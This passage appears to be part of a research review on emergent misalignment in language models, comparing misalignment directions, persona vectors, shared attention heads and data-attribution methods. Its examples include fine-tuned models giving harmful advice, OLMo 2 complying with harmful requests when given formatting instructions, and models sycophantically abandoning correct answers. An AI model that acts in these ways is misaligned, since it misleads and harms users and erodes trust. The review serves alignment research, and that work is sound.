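Nadaf avoided this by measuring how fine-tuning had shifted the activations. The shifts in three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for models with random weight changes of matching size. But random changes don't teach a model anything, so three models trained on good advice in the same fields would be a better control. Learning to give short, confident advice might shift activations the same way whether or not the advice is sound.

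### Persona vectors

Researchers can also extract a direction without a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions extracted from contrasting prompts. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, the method is to prompt a model to exhibit a trait, then to suppress it, and take the difference between the average activations. For the evil vector, Li and colleagues mention instructions to be evil and instructions to be kind. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but also extracted vectors for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor.

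These vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and steering with them could produce or suppress the change. This is better evidence than a similarity between two misaligned models, because the vectors were derived without the fine-tuning data. But Beckmann and Butlin also note that shifts along the different vectors happen together during fine-tuning. A model that has moved along the evil vector has probably moved along others too, so the movement alone doesn't show that the evil vector is the cause.

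Chen and colleagues also tried penalizing movement along a trait's direction during training. According to Nadaf, this failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. As with the relapse after feature blocking, training can evidently still produce a trait in another way when researchers block the first.

### Advice and code

Li and colleagues noticed that in all three datasets behind the convergence claim, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. They extracted directions from models trained on data in other formats. One dataset was the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiment. Another trained a model to express unpopular aesthetic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical advice and the aesthetic tastes as code. For example, a question about whether new supplements affect blood donation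 became a request for a function that returns the same wrong answer.

The table gives their cosine similarities, averaged over layers. The last column gives the squared similarity, which is the fraction of one model's drive that ablating the other model's direction would remove.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity | Drive removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 59% |
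| Olmo 3.1 32B | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | medical advice, aesthetic tastes | 0.80 | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | medical advice, aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 | 1% |

Liking bad recorder music has little in common with giving dangerous medical advice, but in the Qwen rows their directions are more alike than the directions from the same medical advice in two formats. Format therefore seems to affect the direction at least as much as content does. Training on the same content in a different format also caused 52.5% less misalignment on average.

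Li and colleagues then ablated one model's direction in another. The medical version of Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction increased it to 15.28%.

The low similarity explains why the second ablation didn't help, since it would have removed almost none of what was driving the medical model's misalignment, but it doesn't explain why misalignment more than tripled. Perhaps the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that was limiting misalignment in the medical model, such as the assistant features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. Or perhaps ablating any one of many unrelated directions at that layer would have a similar effect, which could be tested by ablating a random direction. The comparison is a clear counterexample to a universal misalignment direction, but it covers only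 one pair of datasets in one model, so it can't show how often transfer fails.

Other work suggests that format matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread easily between subjects when the task stayed the same, but much less when the task changed, even between similar subjects. For instance, a model trained to be a bad tutor was worse on tutoring prompts in other subjects than a model trained to give bad critiques. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code was more misaligned when the prompt looked like code. Ordinary conversations may therefore bring out only part of what such a model has learned, and a direction computed from them could miss the rest.

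Some evidence also counts against a clean split between advice and code. The 20 features that *BLOCK-EM* chose using only financial advice also protected Llama against other kinds of bad data, including vulnerable code. Two models can share a few features even if their overall directions differ.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a different split in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets and asked each model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fit it better. The models trained on medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on legal advice, security advice and insecure code always chose the aligned one. Yet when asked each question ten times, the models trained on legal and security advice gave at least one harmful answer to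 more than 90% of the questions. The format of the data can't explain this split, because the legal dataset also consists of advice.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar behavior here either. Weckauff and colleagues computed a harm direction for each model from its harmful and harmless answers. The medical model's direction had a similarity of 0.70–0.72 with those of the legal and security models, within the 0.65–0.81 range among the three models that called themselves misaligned. So the medical and legal models represent harm similarly but describe themselves in opposite ways. Within each model, the harm direction was also nearly at right angles to a direction for self-assessment. This fits the idea that harmful behavior and self-description have separate causes. However, the two directions come from very different tasks, which would tend to separate them anyway.

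### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, and that a model behaves worst on prompts that resemble its training data. To measure resemblance, they ran the *original* model on the training prompts and averaged its activations to get a center $\mu$. The distance of a new prompt $x$ is then

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\,\mu\big).$$

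They computed this distance for 822 prompts from real conversations, then had a judge model rate how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so nearer prompts tended to get more evil answers. For the original models, the correlation was −0.07. Since the distances come from the original model, they can help predict before training which prompts will bring out the most misbehavior.

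The correlation may be somewhat overstated because Li and colleagues report it at the layer where it was strongest, although it held across many layers. Open-endedness could also explain some of the correlation for the three advice datasets, where nearer prompts were more open-ended and so left more room for a harmful answer. It does not explain the correlation for the insecure-code models, where open-endedness and distance had no such relationship.

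Li and colleagues use distance to argue against the persona explanation. They reason that if fine-tuning gave the model a generally evil persona, it should behave like a model simply told to be evil. They compared the two on 2,000 unfiltered prompts, using four models trained on insecure code. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the same models under an evil instruction.

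That second average combines very different results. With the evil instruction, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo. The Olmo figure is nearly the same as the −0.65 from fine-tuning, so the test doesn't distinguish the instruction from fine-tuning in that model.

Distance from the training data predicts where misbehavior will appear, but this doesn't rule out a persona as the cause. Fine-tuning could strengthen a single bad persona that becomes more active the more a prompt resembles the training data, which would produce the same correlation between distance and misbehavior. Researchers could separate the explanations by ablating a persona direction and checking whether misbehavior falls on both near and distant prompts.

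Li and colleagues added random tokens to the ends of eight questions, which hardly changed the meaning but often changed how evil the answers were. Distance barely predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12 in three models. A misalignment direction computed with Soligo and colleagues' method predicted them well in one model (correlation 0.69) but not in another (−0.06).

What worked best was a new direction for each fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues fitted a vector $v$ to predict the evilness score $y_i$ of each answer from the original model's activations $h_i$:

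$$v=\arg\min_{w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((h_i-\mu)^{\top}w-y_i\big)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

The second term, with strength $\alpha$, keeps the vector small so it doesn't fit noise. The vector's correlations with the effects of the random tokens were between 0.53 and 0.75. So even in an account that rejects a universal misalignment direction, a single direction summarizes much of what one dataset taught one model.

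### Shared attention heads

Similar directions could come from different computations, so Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They focused on attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

They computed each model's misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this turned the activations toward that direction. They ranked 368 heads this way, and three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If each top five were a random draw, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about one in a thousand. Heads that strongly influence the measured layer tend to rank higher in every model, which makes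 overlap more likely than that, but the overlap is still hard to dismiss.

To test whether the heads affect behavior, Haseeb and Tahir had each model write answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those of the original model. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers. The last column gives the average for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
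|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect was large in the financial and sports models and modest in the medical one. Coherence did not fall, so the replacement didn't simply break the models. But two of the five heads in each set aren't shared by all three models, and these may account for some of the reduction.

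A transfer experiment used only the three shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model (the donor) into another (the target) and measured $S$, the target's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. The transfer ratio is

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{donor heads}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}}-S_{\text{original heads}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the donor's heads affect the target's preference as much as the target's own heads do. Heads from the financial and sports models had about as much effect as the target's own, with average ratios from 0.98 to 1.19. Heads from the medical model had less effect, averaging 0.59 in the financial model and 0.83 in the sports model. The three heads therefore seem to function similarly, but not identically, in each model.

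Both experiments used only nine prompts. The transfer ratio ranged from 0.02 on one prompt to 2.73 on another, so the averages could change considerably with different prompts. The transfer experiment also measured preferences between prewritten answers, all from the medical model. It did not test what the models would write themselves.

More importantly, all three datasets consist of advice. Haseeb and Tahir showed that the similarity within this group extends to some of the components that produce it, but Li and colleagues never disputed that the group was similar. The obvious next test is a model trained on insecure code. If the same three heads ranked near the top in that model, the format of the training data would seem much less important.

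### One axis or many?

A single direction is a more plausible shared cause if a model's character varies mostly along one axis. *The Assistant Axis* tested this by having three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon. Each role had five instructions, which were combined with 240 questions to produce 1,200 answers. A judge model helped discard answers that were out of character, and the role's vector was the average of the activations over the rest. Principal component analysis then found the direction along which these vectors varied most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

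The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. It runs from fantastical characters like ghosts and bards to roles that resemble the default assistant, such as evaluator and consultant. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. But Beckmann and Butlin report that explaining 70% of the variation took 4 directions in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The later directions differed between models. The second runs from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma.

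The main axis does not measure misalignment. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. In Nadaf's experiments, the persona directions whose removal prevented misalignment overlap substantially with the assistant direction (average cosine similarity 0.57). After Nadaf took the overlap out of these directions, removing what remained still prevented all the measured misalignment. Losing the assistant persona is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

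Studies with other sets of characters find other axes. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), trait directions from Qwen 2.5 7B varied mainly along a social axis and an intellectual one. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) compared eight reasoning personas, such as solver, verifier and planner, and found that their directions spanned well under eight independent dimensions. The choice of characters probably affects these results, much as dictionary size affects an SAE's features. For example, a list with many ghosts and demons is bound to vary along an axis from ordinary to fantastical.

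*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features for a more detailed comparison of Gemma 3 4B as the default assistant, as a role-played character such as a janitor or a dog, and as the author of a story. Role-played characters kept a core of the assistant's features and added their own features for style and subject in later layers. Characters in stories lacked this core. A persona in this model thus combines shared and specific parts, and a bad persona may well be built the same way.

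Harmful fine-tuning may also do more than move a model along one direction. The evidence is the narrowing of persona activations that Costa and Vicente found after training on insecure code. They measured it with the participation ratio

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and $k$ if it is spread equally over $k$ directions. Adding the same vector to every persona's activations leaves it unchanged. If training on insecure code merely pushed all personas in one bad direction, the ratio would stay the same.

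In the final layer of Qwen3-235B, it fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. This suggests a second change besides any common shift. But the extra fall averaged only half a percentage point over all 94 layers, and each kind of code had only one training run, so the effect could be specific to those runs.

### A common source upstream

Two models' directions can have a very high cosine similarity even if their harmful behaviors have separate causes. Suppose both models have learned a blunt, overconfident tone, and each has also learned a different harmful habit. If the tone accounts for 80% of each direction's squared length and the habits are at right angles to each other, the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Ablating the first model's direction in the second would remove much of the tone. A judge might rate the milder answers as less misaligned,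 although the second model's harmful habit was still mostly intact.

Even when one direction works, others may work too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that predicts and steers which tasks the model prefers. After the researchers removed it, other directions still predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well, but their predictions on new topics became much worse. The removed direction therefore held most of the information that applied across topics, while the remaining ones held topic-specific information. Misalignment could have a similar structure, with one general direction and several that depend on the training data.

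Low similarity can be just as misleading, because dissimilar directions can share a cause. Suppose bad training data leads a model to infer that it is playing a careless author, and let $s$ be the strength of that inference. The inference shifts the activations by $s\,u_{\text{advice}}$ in a conversation and by $s\,u_{\text{code}}$ when the model writes code. These two directions could be at right angles, yet anything that reduces $s$ would reduce misbehavior in both settings. A researcher who compared only the directions would conclude that there were two causes instead of one.

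Nadaf found signs of such a source in Qwen 2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. In each of four fields, including code and sports, Nadaf extracted four directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. The sets overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random sets. The shared directions captured 89% of the code set and 94% of the sports set, so code was hardly an outlier. Adding these persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

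In every field, Nadaf told the model that the speaker was reckless or careful, so some of the overlap may come from how the model represents that instruction. Training data without such an instruction might not affect the same directions.

Noise can also lower the similarity. A direction computed from a small number of misaligned answers contains random error, and the errors in two directions are almost always nearly at right angles. If two models had exactly the same true direction, the error in each estimate would have to be about five times as long as that direction to lower their cosine similarity to 0.04. That much error seems unlikely, and it is easy to check for by splitting one model's answers in half and comparing the directions computed from each half.

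A more direct test would remove Nadaf's shared persona directions from Olmo's activations throughout two fine-tuning runs, one on medical advice and one on insecure code, the datasets whose directions had nothing in common. If this kept both models aligned, and removing random directions kept neither aligned, the two kinds of misalignment would very likely have a common source. If only the medical model stayed aligned, the insecure code must have caused misalignment without relying on the removed directions.

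## Can attribution trace many behaviors to the same training data?

Any common source of different misaligned directions must have come from training, so researchers can also look for it in the training data. In narrow fine-tuning, attribution methods have found examples that make a model misbehave on several kinds of questions, and retraining without them reduced the misbehavior somewhat. With larger and more varied datasets, the methods have traced one behavior to identifiable examples but failed on another. Even a complete success would show only that the behaviors share training data, not that they share a representation or an objective.

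### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out whether an example matters is to remove it, retrain the model and compare. Doing this for thousands of examples takes too long, so influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, start from weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ training examples, then give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

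$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}L(z_j,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\Big].$$

At the minimum, the gradient is zero. Requiring it to stay zero as $\epsilon$ grows gives $d\theta/d\epsilon=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves, and the weights move least in the directions where it curves most. Now let $f(\theta)$ measure a behavior, such as the log-probability of putting needless chocolate in a recipe. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on that behavior is

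$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

A positive score predicts that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the behavior. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the predicted change is $-I_f(z)/N$.

The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too large to compute, so EK-FAC approximates it. Simpler methods replace it with the identity matrix, which reduces the calculation to comparing two gradients. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theory's assumptions also don't hold for language models, because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum and the effect of removing a single example depends heavily on chance differences between training runs. Influence scores are therefore best used to choose which examples to test by retraining.

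### When do two behaviors share their data?

Suppose a model has learned the chocolate, voting and population habits from twelve training examples, and let $H$ be the identity matrix. The influence of an example $z$ is then $\nabla f\cdot r$, where $r=-\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the weights. The model has one weight for a general aim to please graders and one for each habit.

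Strengthening either the aim or the chocolate habit makes needless chocolate more likely, so its gradient is $(1,1,0,0)$. A recipe with needless chocolate raises only the chocolate weight, say by $r=(0,4,0,0)$, and scores 4 for the chocolate habit. A document about pleasing graders raises only the aim weight, say by $r=(3,0,0,0)$, and scores 3 for every habit.

| Training example | Chocolate | Voting | Population |
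|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Document B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recipe with needless chocolate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax advice that ends with an appeal to vote | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Travel advice that cites a population | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Seven ordinary answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $T_k(a)$ be the $k$ examples with the highest scores for behavior $a$. The overlap between two behaviors is

$$O_k(a,b)=\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}.$$

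For $k=3$, any two habits share both documents, so their overlap is 67%, compared with an average of 25% for two random sets of three. For $k=1$, the overlap is zero because the top example for each habit is a demonstration of that habit. An auditor who read only the top examples would conclude that the three habits were unrelated.

Now suppose the model has no general aim, only the three habit weights, and the two documents are lists that mention all three habits. Document A changes the weights by $(3,3,3)$, the chocolate gradient is $(1,0,0)$, and every score in the table stays the same. Removing both documents and retraining would weaken all three habits in either model. High overlap, even when retraining confirms it, shows that the habits share training data but doesn't show what the model learned from that data.

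Real examples can also affect several representations at once. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a linear model that predicts refusal in Llama 3.2 3B from 75 SAE features, then estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change it. Single examples routinely affected several features, and some had their largest effect on a feature they weren't supposed to change. The estimates are rough, since the linear model predicted refusal correctly 67.3% of the time on one set of harmful prompts, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

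High overlap can also come from training examples with unusually large gradients, which score high for almost any behavior. A simple control is to include a behavior that should be unrelated, such as correct arithmetic. If the top examples for arithmetic overlap with the chocolate list as much as the voting list does, the overlap is not evidence of a shared cause.

Low overlap is ambiguous too. If a thousand documents make nearly the same point, each behavior may rank a different few of them at the top because of their wording. The choice of method also affects the ranking. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and found low agreement between methods based on different information, such as gradients, activations and shared words.

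### Bad advice and three kinds of questions

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that different kinds of misbehavior share training data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, cars or education. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had a judge model rate them. They gave misaligned and aligned answers opposite signs in the influence calculation, so features common to both, such as being written in English, largely canceled out.

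To check the scores, they removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained, using 12 combinations of random seed and data order for each condition.

| Career advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores are clearly informative, since removing equal amounts of bad advice had opposite effects depending on how the examples scored. But removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment by only five percentage points, and a random 5% of the data reproduced roughly the full effect. So in this dataset, almost any sizable sample of bad advice can produce the misalignment, and no small group of examples is necessary for it.

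Paulo and colleagues also divided the 44 questions into everyday interpersonal advice, persona and worldview, and safety and harm. Influence scores computed from one group transferred reasonably well to the others, which corresponds to similar columns in the toy example. We would expect this if the behaviors shared a cause in the data, but not if they were unrelated habits.

However, some examples may just teach bad career advice more effectively, and broad misalignment may depend on how well the model has learned that task. In support of this, training on only the least influential fifth of the examples reduced bad answers about careers from about 95% to slightly below 80%. Comparing models that give equally bad career advice but learned it from different examples would show whether some examples spread misbehavior beyond careers more than others.

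The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten Qwen and Llama models and found that each model's scores worked best for filtering its own training data. The most influential examples differed across model families and sizes, so an auditor can't safely reuse a small model's ranking for a larger one.

### Attributing a direction instead of an answer

Paulo and colleagues averaged over hundreds of answers, but many attribution studies start from just one. This tends to give piecemeal results because $\nabla f$ then depends on everything in that answer, including its topic and wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on misaligned opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and added remarks about identity verification, privacy and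 speech laws. The researchers used ordinary influence functions to find influential training data for this answer, then grouped the data by SAE feature. The groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the answer with a direction $v$ at some layer, which may be a persona direction or an SAE feature. The behavior to explain is then how far the activations $a$ on a test prompt $x$ extend along that direction, $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$. For the same revenge prompt, this method found the topics of historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, mostly from the misaligned half of the data. Its top feature scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature from ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means little because the first score measures a change in an activation and the second a change in a loss.

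Computing the full version is slow, so Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper ones in four steps.

1. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_v$ is $J_{\text{test}}^{\top}v$, and the gradient of the training loss is $J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\nabla_a L(z)$.
2. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The influence becomes $-v^{\top}J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\nabla_a L(z)$.
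3. Replace the product $J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^{\top}$ with the identity matrix as well. This leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$, which measures whether training on $z$ would push the activations along $v$.
4. Approximate that push by the difference between the activations on the training answer $y$ and on the answer $y'$ that the model would have given by itself:

$$I_v(z)\;\propto\;v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

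This last formula is the projection difference that Chen and colleagues used with their persona vectors. Leaving out $y'$ makes it even faster, because the model no longer has to write an answer to every training prompt. The resulting "vector filter" scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence.

The third step is the crudest because it removes the test prompt from the formula, and with it any information about how training on one kind of text affects the model's behavior on another. This is probably why the low-compute versions did worst where the training data least resembled the test questions.

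Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets in which half the examples were harmless. The other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in math problems. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four, at reducing evil answers by removing high-scoring data and at increasing them by removing low-scoring data. The versions that need less compute did well on opinions and medical advice. On the math mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the bad examples. The results were most striking for insecure code, where training on the full mixed dataset produced an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on the highest-scoring examples alone made it about ten times as high.

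The researchers also tried the methods on about 10,000 real conversation trees written by volunteers, 2–3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning an unaligned Qwen model on all of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. A model fine-tuned on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest followed instructions equally well and had an evil score of 0.8.

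Concept Influence is limited as a tool for finding a shared cause because it assumes that somebody already has the right direction. If $v$ is the average of ten unrelated habits, as in the toy example of the ten quirks, the method will return data for all ten and make them look connected. It can show which data strengthens a candidate cause, but showing that the candidate is a cause requires other evidence. A useful check would be to attribute each habit separately as well, and see whether the examples that score high for $v$ also score high for every habit.

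### Harmful requests in OLMo 2

The experiments so far used deliberately corrupted data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* instead studies a problem that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests before preference training with DPO, but afterward it complied if the request included a formatting instruction. For instance, it would write a message spreading false information about a competitor if told to use no more than 50 words, but still refused without the word limit.

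Goodfire represents both behaviors and training examples as differences in activations, all computed with the model from before preference training. For a prompt that the two versions answer differently, the behavior vector is

$$b=\bar h(\text{answer after training})-\bar h(\text{answer before training}),$$

where $\bar h$ averages the activations over the text. Each training example has a preferred and a rejected answer, which give

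$$t=\bar h(\text{preferred answer})-\bar h(\text{rejected answer}).$$

If $b$ and $t$ have a high cosine similarity, the example rewards the same kind of change that the model went on to show.

To find behaviors without choosing them beforehand, the researchers computed this similarity for random pairs of test prompts and training examples and clustered the resulting grid. The grid resembles the toy table of influence scores, with prompts in place of habits. One cluster concerned formatting, and another concerned longer greetings. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. In one, the training examples rewarded compliance, but in the other they rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model learned. The clusters also mixed the formatting problem with other harmful requests, and Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have identified that problem.

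For the main test, the researchers averaged the behavior vectors of 150 harmful requests into one probe and ranked all 378,000 training examples by their similarity to it. The top examples were mostly requests for crude or explicit content, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. They then changed the data and repeated the preference training.

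| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 examples | 63% |
| Swap preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove all data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the examples did not hurt performance on tests of math, instruction following or unnecessary refusal, but swapping the answers slightly reduced math performance. At 30,000 examples, the probe did better than a gradient-based method and a judge model, though both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest examples. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

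This is strong evidence that the method can find data responsible for one behavior. It also generalized to other kinds of formatting instructions, which suggests that these variants share data. The evidence doesn't show whether the same examples also caused the longer greetings or any other change. The researchers already have all the retrained models, so they could find out with little extra work by measuring the other surfaced behaviors in them.

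### When no single example shows the behavior

The largest reduction came from removing whole source models, so part of the cause may lie in how developers made the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this seems to explain almost all of the behavior. OLMo 3 7B sometimes gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the data contained no clear example of this behavior. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples.

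Blank and colleagues applied Goodfire's method, but removing up to 60,000 examples had only weak effects. The cause turned out to be the pair of models that had written the answers. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on this half alone gave a rate of 35%. After the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it was 0.6%. They then trained 15 models with different pairs of writers and found that

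$$\ln\frac{s_{\text{preferred}}}{s_{\text{rejected}}}$$

explained 76% of the variance in the new models' rates, where each $s$ is how often the writer itself gives in.

Here the training data contains a clear cause, but no ranking of individual examples can isolate it because every example carries a little of it. The same cause could easily be behind other behaviors too. Qwen3-32B must differ from Qwen3-0.6B in many habits, and preference training may pass them all on together. Blank and colleagues measured only one habit. To test whether one choice by the developers explains them all, researchers could measure ten habits in the same 15 models and check whether each follows the corresponding ratio between the writers.

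### From persona features to web pages

If a model already had a bad persona before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data can't explain where it came from. Vetter and colleagues looked for its origin in pretraining data. They ran one million web documents, spread equally over 24 topics, through the models. For each of 23 of the features that had made models misaligned under steering, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation.

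The top documents were similar for all the models. Many described villains, manipulation or domination, including pages about fictional characters and first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm instead responded to a mocking tone on all sorts of topics. The source therefore looks more like several kinds of writing than one, which is consistent with several overlapping features producing misalignment.

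However, this retrieval is weak evidence about origins. The researchers hand-picked features with sinister descriptions, and those descriptions were based on the texts that activate each feature most, so the top documents could be expected to contain villains. The models' actual pretraining data is also secret, so it is unknown whether it included these documents.

A better test was to fine-tune models on the documents. For 21 of the 23 features, training on the top 1,000 documents made the feature more active, as expected. To see whether the documents could also cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues turned those for three of the features into pairs of prompts and answers. In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In another, it used each document only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer. The table shows the rate of misaligned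 answers after training on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text, cleaned up | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic, based on the feature's documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic, based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written text also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, so the few misaligned answers are hard to interpret. The synthetic pairs caused more misalignment and much less incoherence, but the misalignment was still far below the 35% that bad medical advice caused in Gemma 3. Pairs based on one model's feature also caused misalignment in the other model.

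The random documents show that content matters, because synthetic writing alone doesn't account for the effect. But Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the human text failed because people wrote it or because web pages make poor answers to prompts. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role, and that text written as an assistant's answer does this more efficiently. Having people write harmful answers to ordinary prompts would separate the two explanations.

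### Finding the property or something that accompanies it

An attribution method can give a document a high score because it contains what the model learned or because it contains something that usually appears alongside it. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test of this on small models similar to GPT-2. They trained one model on the full data and another without any sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun or a particular fact. They then kept only the test questions that the full-data model got right and the other got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for these questions, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

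The researchers scored each training sentence by how much more it influenced the right answer than a wrong one, which should cancel influences common to both. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the relevant property when the test sentence was like "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a standard keyword search found them perfectly. The methods found reflexives considerably better in models trained on less text. Many of the retrieved sentences without reflexives were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

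Facts were harder to trace. For a question about Paris being the capital of France, one would expect the top sentences to mention both. But in the models trained on Wikipedia, even the method that was most consistent overall found both parts of a fact in only 19% of the top ten sentences, and just one part in 66%. Some of these sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled all gradients to the same length so that large ones wouldn't dominate, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

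An audit could easily run into the same problem. Documents that mention chocolate are far more common than documents that say graders like it, so running attribution on the chocolate habit might return ordinary recipes, and running it on the voting habit might return election news. The two lists would then not overlap, even if both habits came from the same documents about graders. The test models were tiny, and influence functions may find more abstract connections in larger ones. But nobody has run this kind of controlled removal for something as abstract as an aim.

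Luo and colleagues found a different weakness when they tested attribution on four models with one to seven billion parameters. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on the tendency to admit that a question has no known answer, then either deleted the top or bottom 2.5% or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had large effects.

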